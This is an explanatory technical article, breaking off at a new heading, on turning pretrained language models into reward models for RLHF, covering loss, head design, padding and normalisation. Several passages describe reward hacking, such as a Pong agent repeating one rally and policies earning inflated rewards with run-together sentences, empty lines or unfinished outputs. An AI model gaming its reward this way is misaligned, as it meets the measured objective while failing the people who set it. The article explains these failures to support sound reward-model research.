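# Building reward models from the weights of pretrained generative models

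## What a reward model is and why it starts from a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating how good the response is. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a language model to give responses that people prefer. RLHF generates far more responses than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead.

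Developers rarely train a reward model for text from scratch. They copy the weights of an existing language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) with a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on human comparisons. The copied weights retain what the network learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on text prediction. Copying them is supposed to make the reward model more stable to train and better at judging outputs unlike those in its training data.

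### The three steps of RLHF

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Their procedure has the three steps that define the method.

The first step is to collect comparisons. For each post, the team sampled summaries from several sources, including the current model, its starting version and the post's author. Hired labelers then picked the better of two summaries. They did not score each summary separately because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had found, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Labelers can also rank a larger batch. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI had labelers rank four to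 nine responses per prompt for its InstructGPT models, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

In the second step, the team trains the reward model on these comparisons with supervised learning. For each pair, training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

The third step trains the policy, which is the generative model that the whole exercise is meant to improve. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it once, as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. They also subtracted a penalty from the score:

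$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the post, y the summary, r the reward model's score, π the policy, and π with the label SFT the model from which the policy started. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses, here human-written summaries. The penalty grows as the policy gives its summaries more probability than the starting model would. If the policy makes a summary four times as likely, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with the team's β of 0.05 the penalty lowers the summary's reward by about 0.07. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of output. It also keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which matters because nobody has checked its scores on other kinds of text.

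### A language model as a backbone and an output layer

A language model predicts the next token in two stages, and converting it into a reward model separates them. The first stage, the backbone, consists of all the layers below the output layer. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers, where each position can draw on the positions before it. At every position, the backbone produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. The second stage, the unembedding, is the original output layer. It applies a linear map to the hidden state to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

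The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used has 774 million parameters, 36 layers, a hidden state of 1,280 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its unembedding is therefore a 50,257 by 1,280 matrix, with about 64 million weights. A reward model outputs one score instead of 50,257, so a new layer with 1,280 weights, called the reward head, can replace the whole matrix, and the backbone can stay as it is.

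Pretraining shaped the hidden state to predict the next token, though, not to encode whether a response is good. The hidden state may encode this anyway, since telling careful answers from careless ones can help a network predict how a careful answer continues. Further training on comparisons can also reshape the backbone. How much of what a reward model needs is already there after pretraining, and how much further training must add, is an empirical question.

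### The Bradley-Terry loss

Turning comparisons into a training signal takes an assumption about how judgments arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert's derivation starts by giving each item a positive strength p, so that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). The strength of a response is the exponential of its reward, and dividing through gives

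$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_c)}}{e^{r(x, y_c)} + e^{r(x, y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where y_c is the response the judge chose, y_r is the one the judge rejected, and σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The strengths are then 3.32 and 1.49, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is 3.32 / 4.81 = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge had picked the other response, the same rewards would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training pushes on the gap between the rewards with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability of the judge's choice,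 which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

A probability fits the data better than a hard rule because labelers disagree. In Stiennon et al.'s training set, labelers agreed with one another on only 72% of comparisons.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 6.2 and 5.4 give the same probability and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. As far as the loss goes, a reward of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. In principle, this isn't a problem for the third step, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes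 the policy's expected reward by the same amount whatever the policy does.

Teams fix the zero point by convention. Christiano, Leike and colleagues shifted their rewards to a mean of zero in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), because the position of the rewards is "underdetermined by our learning problem". Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries had an average reward of zero.

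The comparisons do constrain how far apart the rewards lie. Doubling the two rewards to 2.4 and 0.8 doubles the gap and raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. Scale also affects the policy, because the penalty in step three stays the same size when the rewards double and so restrains the policy half as much.

### From small networks to copied language models

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained the first reward models of this modern line on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, without using a language model. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which one showed better things happening. The team summed the predicted reward over each clip, then applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the two sums. The paper compares the resulting scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the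 other.

Their reward networks were tiny. For the robots, the team used two layers of 64 units. For Atari, it used four convolutional layers of 16 filters each, which read four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output. According to the appendix, the team "pretrained" the Atari network for 200 epochs, but this was training on comparisons before the game-playing agent started to learn, not generative training. The team had only 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. To make the reward function more reliable, it averaged several independently trained networks, penalised large weights, and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

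Ziegler and colleagues, several of them from the same group, applied the method to text two years later and began the practice of copying the language model's weights into the reward model. They reasoned that a reward model for text "needs to understand language", so they started theirs as a random linear function of the final output of the language model's backbone. The idea came from Radford and colleagues, who in 2018 had fine-tuned a generatively pretrained model for other language tasks. Labelers chose the best of four responses instead of the better of two, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. The loss was a softmax over the four rewards, which with two options is the Bradley-Terry formula.

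The policy and the reward model started from the same weights but were separate networks. The team had tried using one network for both but gave up because the reward task had at most 60,000 labelled samples, compared with two million training episodes for the policy. When new labels arrived during training, the team retrained the reward model from the original language model, with a new random layer on top.

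Stiennon and colleagues then gave the method its now-familiar form. They trained reward models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on pairs, using the loss given above. They started from a language model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on summaries and added a randomly initialised linear head. By 2024 this starting point was widely accepted. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe people making reward models "by copying the original language model" and training the copy on preference data, and Lambert's textbook calls a small linear head on a language model the most common implementation.

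The argument for starting a reward model from a language model is mostly about the quantity of data. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) says a reward model needs a pretrained language model as its base because matching human preferences takes broad command of language. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. Each post ran to at most 512 tokens and each summary to about 48, so the whole set contains roughly 40 million tokens at most. Pretraining had used 200 to 300 billion tokens, at least 5,000 times as many, and nobody could expect a network to learn English from the comparisons alone. This is a good reason to start from some pretrained model, but it doesn't establish how much the copied weights improve stability or generalisation, or what drawbacks they bring.

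### What stability and generalisation mean

Below, stability refers to the second step of the pipeline, fitting the reward model. Training is stable if it does not diverge, meaning the loss does not blow up or stay at the level of random guessing, and if the finished reward model depends little on the learning rate and the random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run, here mainly the starting values of the new head and the order of the data.

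These choices still matter when the reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten seeds for their reward models and kept the best, because they found that both data order and head initialisation affected the results. This is a sensible way to get a good reward model but a poor way to learn about stability, since the best run's score doesn't show how much the runs varied.

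Complaints that RLHF is unstable are often about something other than reward model training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", but it is describing the entire pipeline, including the reinforcement learning in step three. The policy can turn out badly even when the reward model trained without problems.

Generalisation has two parts. One is out-of-distribution accuracy, which is how often the reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly when the prompts or responses differ in kind from its training data. The other is resistance to overoptimisation, where the policy's reward-model score keeps rising while its true quality falls.

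The standard measure of the first part is ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50%. The size of the gap between the two rewards doesn't matter, so a pair with rewards of 0.41 and 0.40 counts as much as a pair with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4.

RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) measures ranking accuracy on 2,985 prompts covering chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Lambert and colleagues picked pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact, and added older preference test sets as a fifth section at half weight. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Most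 of its 1,865 prompts are human-written and had not appeared in earlier evaluations.

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not measure how well a reward model resists overoptimisation. The test pairs stay the same, while a policy in training shifts towards whatever earns reward, including responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model could rank 95% of test pairs correctly and still fail badly if the policy learns to produce responses like those in the other 5%. Christiano and colleagues saw an example of this in Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

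*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classifies overoptimization as a special case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which a system meets its objective as literally stated but not as intended. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

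Reward models with copied backbones can also be overoptimised. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with penalties of varying strength for leaving the starting model, and had labelers compare the summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. Testing whether pretrained weights delay this turning point requires many judgments of true quality. The 2022 paper on overoptimisation obtained these from a fixed "gold" reward model instead of human annotators, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recounts. The experimenter trains a second reward model on the gold model's preferences, optimises a policy against it, and records the gold score as the policy moves away from its starting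 point.

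## Replacing the output layer

Converting a language model into a reward model requires little change to its architecture. The developer replaces the unembedding with a linear map from the hidden state to a single number, chooses the token at which to read that number, and trains the model on comparisons. Simple mistakes can ruin the result, such as reading the score one token too early or initializing the new layer at the wrong scale.

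Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented these steps closely in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation pipeline on Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds and used the same learning rate throughout.

### One direction in place of a vocabulary

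Dropping the unembedding can shrink a model noticeably. Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its unembedding therefore holds some 525 million weights, and a reward model made from it has about 7.5 billion parameters instead of 8. Other language models use one matrix twice, first to turn input tokens into vectors and again, transposed, as the unembedding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this weight tying as usual in modern models. After conversion, a tied model still needs the matrix on its input side and loses only the second use. (Some reward models keep the unembedding and take their score from the probability of particular tokens instead.)

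The new layer computes

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where h is the hidden state at the chosen token, w the head's weights and b an optional constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the reward measures how far h extends along it.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built around this direction. Each transformer layer adds to the hidden state, so the reward splits into one contribution per layer. For about 695 RewardBench pairs, Nadaf projected the running sum after each layer onto w and found the layer where the gap between the two responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with a plain single-output head, this happened about 90% of the way through the 32 layers.

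Despite that figure, the lower layers may hold information about quality along other directions, which the upper layers then turn towards w. Nadaf also found that a component's share of the reward was a poor guide to its importance. When he swapped a component's output between the preferred and the dispreferred response, the effect on the Skywork model's reward had a rank correlation of −0.26 with the component's share.

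### Where to read the score

The head can turn the hidden state at any token into a numerical score. In a causal language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole response. For example, a score read halfway through cannot reflect a factual error in the final sentence. An encoder with two-way attention would not have this limitation. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* describes a head that takes pooled hidden states as input, but reward models commonly use only the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token, a special marker that closes each response.

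The Bradley-Terry loss then applies at that position alone. Training puts no direct constraint on the head's output anywhere else, and the output elsewhere looks nothing like a rating. Huang and colleagues give the scores of a 1B reward model along a summary that a 1B policy wrote, of which these are a selection:

| Token | Be | GF | for | me | alone | ? | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
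| Score | −4.87 | −4.99 | −7.04 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The summary's reward is 0.65. Scores at earlier tokens are almost always negative, a pattern the team saw with all its policies and reward models. The loss never compared scores at these earlier positions, so the −7.04 at "for" does not measure the quality of the text up to that word, and the row of scores does not show the summary improving as it takes shape.

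A small indexing error can therefore change the reward substantially. A program that read this summary's reward at "alone", two tokens early, would record −1.83, which is 2.48 too low. The standard deviation of the 1B models' rewards over the whole validation set was only about 1.7.

Padding makes it easy to read the score from the wrong token. All sequences in a batch must have the same length, so the program fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Huang and colleagues pad on the right during reward model training, then find the end marker by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. This works only if the padding token and the end marker are different. Many developers use the end marker as padding, which the team advises against. The search would then stop at the end marker itself, and stepping back would give the question mark's score, 0.24. If the same shift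 occurs throughout training, the reward model can learn to put its score one token earlier, and little harm follows. The error is serious when training and later use read the score from different positions.

Huang and colleagues object to the shared token because of its effect on the policy. Supervised fine-tuning leaves padding out of the loss, so if the end marker counts as padding, the model never learns to produce it and often keeps writing until the length limit. Such a response has no valid reward, because it ends in an ordinary word and the reward model learned to score only end markers.

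To address this, the team gives every response without an end marker a fixed score of −1. It took the idea from Ziegler and colleagues and suspects that Stiennon and colleagues did the same. A fixed score discourages unfinished responses only if finished ones usually score higher. For one Reddit post in the paper, the 6.9B reward model gives the supervised model's summary −3.42 and the human-written one −1.66. Both scores are below −1, so a policy that could do no better on that post would score highest by never finishing its summary. The team's trained policies did learn to end their summaries, but the fixed score has to suit the scale of the rewards.

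Padding sequences on the left instead of the right barely changes the reward model's scores, as long as the attention layers mask the padding. The reward model is trained with padding on the right, but in the third step of RLHF it receives sequences padded on the left, because the policy needs left-padded prompts to generate text in batches. For the 6.9B reward model, the average difference in score was about 0.0005.

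A reward model can also read the reward at a token reserved for that purpose instead of the end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues report that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said newer OpenAI systems do this.

### Starting values of the head

The backbone starts with pretrained weights, but the head has to be initialized from scratch. Huang and colleagues draw each of the head's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d+1), where d is the size of the hidden state. They say this corrects a typo in the appendix by Stiennon and colleagues, which gives N(0, 1/(d+1)), while the released code uses the square root.

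The disagreement may be only one of notation. In statistics, the second entry in N(0, ·) is usually the variance, and a variance of 1/(d+1) is the same as a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1). The distinction still matters when copying the formulas into code. With d = 2,048, using 1/(d+1) as the standard deviation would make the weights 45 times too small, and using 1/√(d+1) as the variance would make them almost 7 times too large.

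Drawing the initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1) keeps the starting rewards at the same scale whatever the size of the model. Suppose the backbone's last normalisation step leaves hidden states with a length of about √d, so that a typical entry is about 1 in size. The reward w · h is then a sum of d random terms whose variances add up to d/(d+1), or nearly 1. Each response therefore starts with a meaningless reward, typically about 1 above or below zero. If the weights had a fixed standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation of the starting rewards would be 0.64 at d = 1,024 and 1.28 at d = 4,096.

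The loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, which is usually smaller than the rewards themselves because two responses to one prompt tend to have similar hidden states. If the hidden states have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2d(1 − 0.9) = 0.2d, so the gap has a variance of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. A gap of 0.45 corresponds to a preference of σ(0.45) = 0.61, so the reward model may arbitrarily favour one response with that probability before any training. With a similarity of 0.99, the standard deviation would be 0.14 and the preference 0.54.

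If the head starts at zero, every response has reward 0 and every predicted preference is 0.50. The average starting loss is log 2 = 0.69, only slightly below the roughly 0.72 for the random head in the example. The first update differs more. The gradient for the head is proportional to the difference between the two hidden states, so a zero head can learn from the first pair. The gradient for the backbone is proportional to w, which is zero, so the backbone does not change for one step while the head turns towards a direction that already separates chosen from rejected responses. A random head pushes the backbone along a random direction from the first step, and *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that this can distort pretrained features.

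*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends initializing the value head, a closely related layer that predicts future reward during PPO, near zero. Large initial values make its predictions badly wrong and the policy updates unstable. The guide suggests either drawing the weights from N(0, 1/√d) or setting them to zero, but these options are not equivalent. If 1/√d is the standard deviation, the weights are small, but hidden states with norm √d still produce outputs with a standard deviation of about 1.

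None of these works trains the same backbone on the same data with a zero head and with a random one, which would settle the choice. The nearest evidence is the variation between seeds in Huang and colleagues' reward models. These reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% validation accuracy in order of model size, with a standard deviation across four seeds of at most 0.4 percentage points. The seeds varied both the head and the supervised fine-tuning that preceded reward training, so the head's random initial values cannot have mattered much to overall ranking accuracy in this setup. Stiennon and colleagues, however, did see an effect of head initialisation.

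The team's reward models also transferred well to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which they had never trained on, scoring 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6%. But all the models had copied backbones, so the result cannot show how much the copying contributed.

Similar accuracy across seeds did not guarantee a usable reward either. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, on only about 40% of pairs. Two of the 1B policies trained against them earned high rewards but were badly overoptimised. Their summaries had whole sentences run together without spaces, and the judge preferred them to the human references less than 20% of the time.

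### Centring and scaling the rewards

Two reward models that rank responses equally well can give very different average scores, because adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. At 2.8B parameters, the mean reward on Huang and colleagues' validation set had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, although accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points. For this reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences in reward separately for each configuration. Fixed rewards, such as the −1 for unfinished responses, make sense only once the scores have a defined zero.

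The simplest way to set the zero point is to shift all the scores by the same amount after training, which doesn't change their ranking. Huang and colleagues followed Stiennon and colleagues in shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries had a mean reward of 0, and they stored the shift in the head's constant b.

The alternative is to centre the rewards during training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, describes an extra loss term that Eisenstein and colleagues proposed in 2023:

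$$\lambda \, \big(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r)\big)^2$$

The library's recommended λ is 0.01. With rewards of 6.2 and 5.4, the extra term adds 0.01 × (6.2 + 5.4)² = 1.35 to a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.37. With rewards of 0.4 and −0.4, the Bradley-Terry loss is the same, but the extra term is zero. The extra term depends only on the sum of the rewards, so it does not directly shrink the gap between them.

The two methods affect comparisons across prompts differently. Adjusting b shifts all scores by the same constant, so any offsets between prompts remain. The extra loss pulls the midpoint of the two scores in each training pair towards zero, whatever the prompt. Because it pulls a pair of poor responses towards the same midpoint as a pair of excellent ones, each score becomes closer to a rating of a response relative to others for the same prompt.

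Normalisation often includes dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, which does affect the policy. Dividing by 1.9, the standard deviation for Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward models, has the same effect on the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for leaving the starting model as raising the penalty from β = 0.05 to about 0.095. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports highly unstable first runs, in which the policy earned inflated rewards with empty lines, random characters and broken-off words. To stabilise training, the researchers then normalised the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start, and learning became slow. If the original standard deviation was above 1, normalising also strengthened the penalty relative to the rewards, which may explain part of the improvement.

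Some PPO code rescales the rewards again in every batch, a step called whitening. When Huang and colleagues tried it, the policies wrote shorter summaries and won a lower share of comparisons.

### Training and current library defaults

Once the head is in place, training can update all the weights or only some of them. Huang and colleagues updated the whole network for one pass over 92,858 comparisons. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* describes a less resource-intensive method that trains the backbone through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the copied weights unchanged and learns small matrices that modify their effect. The new scoring layer has no pretrained weights to modify, so the researchers trained it in full.

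This exception is easy to forget. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the current manual page for TRL's reward trainer, strongly recommends listing the head, named "score", among the modules to train and save alongside the LoRA matrices. If the head stayed frozen at its random starting values, the LoRA matrices would have to shift the hidden states towards an arbitrary direction.

TRL's RewardTrainer loads any language model as a sequence classifier and sets the number of outputs to one. In an earlier Hugging Face forum post, *Training RewardTrainer*, a user was confused about the number of outputs because the example code gave GPT-2 two, the default for classification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the resulting head in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that TRL is built on, as a linear map from the last token's hidden state to one number.

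Several TRL defaults bear on the problems above:

- If the tokenizer has no padding token, the trainer uses the end-of-sequence token, the practice Huang and colleagues warn against.
- It drops any pair in which either response, together with the prompt, exceeds 1,024 tokens. Cutting such texts short would remove the end marker and leave the score at an arbitrary word.
- Dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, is off. Huang and colleagues also turned it off.
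- Reward centring is off unless the user sets a coefficient. EasyDeL, another training library, applies it by default at 0.1, ten times TRL's recommended strength.
- The learning rate is 0.0001, about 33 times the 0.000003 that Huang and colleagues used, and Hugging Face suggests about 0.001 when training only adapters such as LoRA.

A developer who accepts the defaults therefore gets a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary.

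### A second layer in the head

A two-layer head puts a hidden layer with a non-linear function between the backbone and the output, so the score can be a non-linear function of the backbone's hidden state. The benefit is doubtful when the backbone is also trained, because its last block is already non-linear and can learn hidden states from which a single linear layer can compute the score. A second layer is more useful on a frozen backbone, where the hidden states cannot adapt. If both layers start at zero without bias terms, neither receives a gradient and the head never learns, so only the final layer can safely start at zero.

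No paper discussed here compares a two-layer head with a linear one on the same backbone and data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) adds a "residual correction head" for a narrower purpose. This head learns adjustments to the reward to counter cases where rewording a response without changing its meaning reverses the reward model's preference.

### Several attributes and a gate

A head can also output several numbers, each a rating of one attribute such as correctness or verbosity. A head with k outputs can learn directly from k human or machine ratings by minimising the squared error between its outputs and those ratings. This preserves information that is lost when ratings are converted to comparisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that two responses rated 1 and 5 then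 become the same training example as two rated 2 and 3.

Ranking responses still requires a single score. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained regression heads on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with attribute ratings. To combine the heads' outputs into one score, they searched over weights in steps of 0.05, with some weights restricted to zero or below, and chose the combination that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. Because a weighted sum of linear outputs is also linear, the resulting scorer has the same form as a plain reward head and differs only in how its parameters are learned.

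The team trained both regression heads and Bradley-Terry heads on 40 language models. This does not isolate the effect of the head, because the regression models were trained for two passes on ratings and the Bradley-Terry models for one pass on comparisons. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) mentions a closer test in its list of lessons learned, in which reward models trained by least squares to predict ratings were about as accurate as those trained on comparisons.

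Fixed weights treat all prompts alike, although safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. Wang and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on the prompt in their reward model, ArmoRM. They built it in stages on a frozen backbone:

1. They took the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and saved its hidden states.
2. They fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets, which an ordinary regression solver could do on a CPU.
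3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each output, chosen so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Most of the attributes had correlated strongly with it.
4. They trained a gate, a small network with three hidden layers, on ten sets of comparisons. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one.

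The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected outputs. The gate adds little computation because, with causal attention, the hidden state at the end of the prompt does not depend on the response, and the backbone computes it anyway. The weights are fixed for any one prompt, so ArmoRM still scores responses to that prompt along a single direction, though the direction changes from prompt to prompt.

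ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its backbone. It gained about 12 points on the tricky chat questions and 11 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. Because the backbone was frozen, the gain must come from information already in its hidden states that the original head didn't use. But the backbone had already been trained on preferences, so the result doesn't show how much of that information came from generative pretraining. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because ArmoRM's new layers learned from additional ratings and comparisons, and the paper doesn't report a version with fixed weights in place of the gate or one without the verbosity correction.

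### A layer of sparse features

Attribute heads name the outputs but leave the hidden state hard to interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of more readable features between the hidden state and the head. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features out of a very large set. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

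To build their reward model, SARM, the researchers trained the autoencoder on hidden states from halfway up a Llama-3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the states at the ends of sentences, because a reward depends on whole passages more than on single words. Their settings give 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, with at most 192 active at once. They then discarded the upper half of the Llama-3 model, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the remaining layers and a linear head on comparisons.

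Each active feature adds its strength times its head weight to the reward. GPT-4o labelled the features based on texts that activated them. For example, a feature for derogatory language had a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations had a positive weight. When the researchers scaled the weight of one safety feature, rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose, while rewards for other responses barely changed. Researchers can therefore inspect and edit how the head calculates rewards. However, the weights don't show what makes a feature active, and Nadaf's results for two other reward models are a reason not to infer causes from a feature's contribution to the reward.

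The version built from an 8B model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The score was 71.5 when the autoencoder was trained on all tokens instead of sentence ends, and 68.4 when a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size replaced the encoder. The pretrained features therefore added about 5 points over the random layer. The random layer's score is also the closest available measurement of the effect of a larger head, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for a plain linear head on the same halved backbone, so it is unclear whether the random layer was better or worse than no extra layer.

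On the same benchmark, Skywork's reward model, which has a plain head, scored 71.8, while ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs and a gate, scored 66.5. Both have Llama backbones of about the same size, but they started from different checkpoints and were trained on different data. Those differences evidently outweighed any gain from ArmoRM's more elaborate head.

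## What the pretrained weights contribute

A reward head can only use features that the hidden state already contains, so the benefit of starting from a language model's weights depends on what those features are. If pretraining gives responses with similar meanings similar hidden states, a reward learned from one response should carry over to its paraphrases.

### How one comparison changes other rewards

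Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out this effect for a linear head on a fixed backbone. Take a training pair whose chosen and rejected responses have hidden states h_c and h_r, and let w be the head's weights. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_c - h_r)\big)$$

Its gradient with respect to w is −g(h_c − h_r), where g is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore adds ηg(h_c − h_r) to w. Any other response, with hidden state h, has reward w · h, so the step changes its reward by

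$$\Delta r = \eta \, g \; h \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

The reward rises if h has a larger inner product with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's, and falls if the inner product is smaller. The words of the response affect the reward only through h.

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with some statement, and the hidden state has just two numbers. The first is high for agreement and low for disagreement, and the second measures formality. The judge preferred "I agree completely" to "I doubt that". The head starts at zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and g is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the head moves to 0.05 × (1.8, −0.2) = (0.09, −0.01), and the rewards change as follows:

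| Response | Role | Hidden state | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I agree completely" | chosen in training | (1.0, 0.2) | +0.088 |
| "I doubt that" | rejected in training | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.076 |
| "Yes, absolutely" | unseen | (0.9, 0.5) | +0.076 |
| "No, never" | unseen | (−0.9, 0.3) | −0.084 |

"Yes, absolutely" shares no words with either training response, but it gains almost as much reward as the response the judge chose. This gain depends entirely on the hidden state the backbone gives it. If that state were (0.1, 0.9), the reward would not change. A randomly initialised network starts out close to this case, because its vectors for "agree" and "yes" are independent random draws, and two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude.

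The head in this example also learned to score formality slightly lower, because the rejected response was more formal. Every difference between the two hidden states enters the update, whether or not the judge cared about it. The comparisons therefore determine which reward the head learns, even when good features make the right one learnable. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL model, which reads both images and text, with human captions as the chosen responses and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The head scored 36% on a preference benchmark, below chance, and favoured captions that described things not in the image. The researchers attribute this to the two kinds of caption differing in author, length and style as well as accuracy.

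Razin and colleagues also prove what such training converges to when the hidden states are fixed, the training responses are one token long, and some head can rank the whole training set correctly. Under these strict conditions, the head's direction approaches the one that separates chosen from rejected hidden states by the widest margin. After enough training, the head correctly ranks every unseen pair that this direction ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the hidden states, so the value of pretraining remains an empirical question.

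Their experiment on paraphrases gives some idea of that value. They took prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement, wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The reward models then ranked paraphrases of the responses with 100% accuracy. Rewards computed from token probabilities failed the same test. The widest-margin direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for base models. The base-model result is more informative here because those models learned from text prediction without later training on instructions.

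Telling agreement from disagreement is an easy task, though, and the experiment included no randomly initialised network. On UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, the reward models lost accuracy when GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses. The experiments also trained the whole network, which adds terms to the update that the formula leaves out.

### Pretrained against random weights

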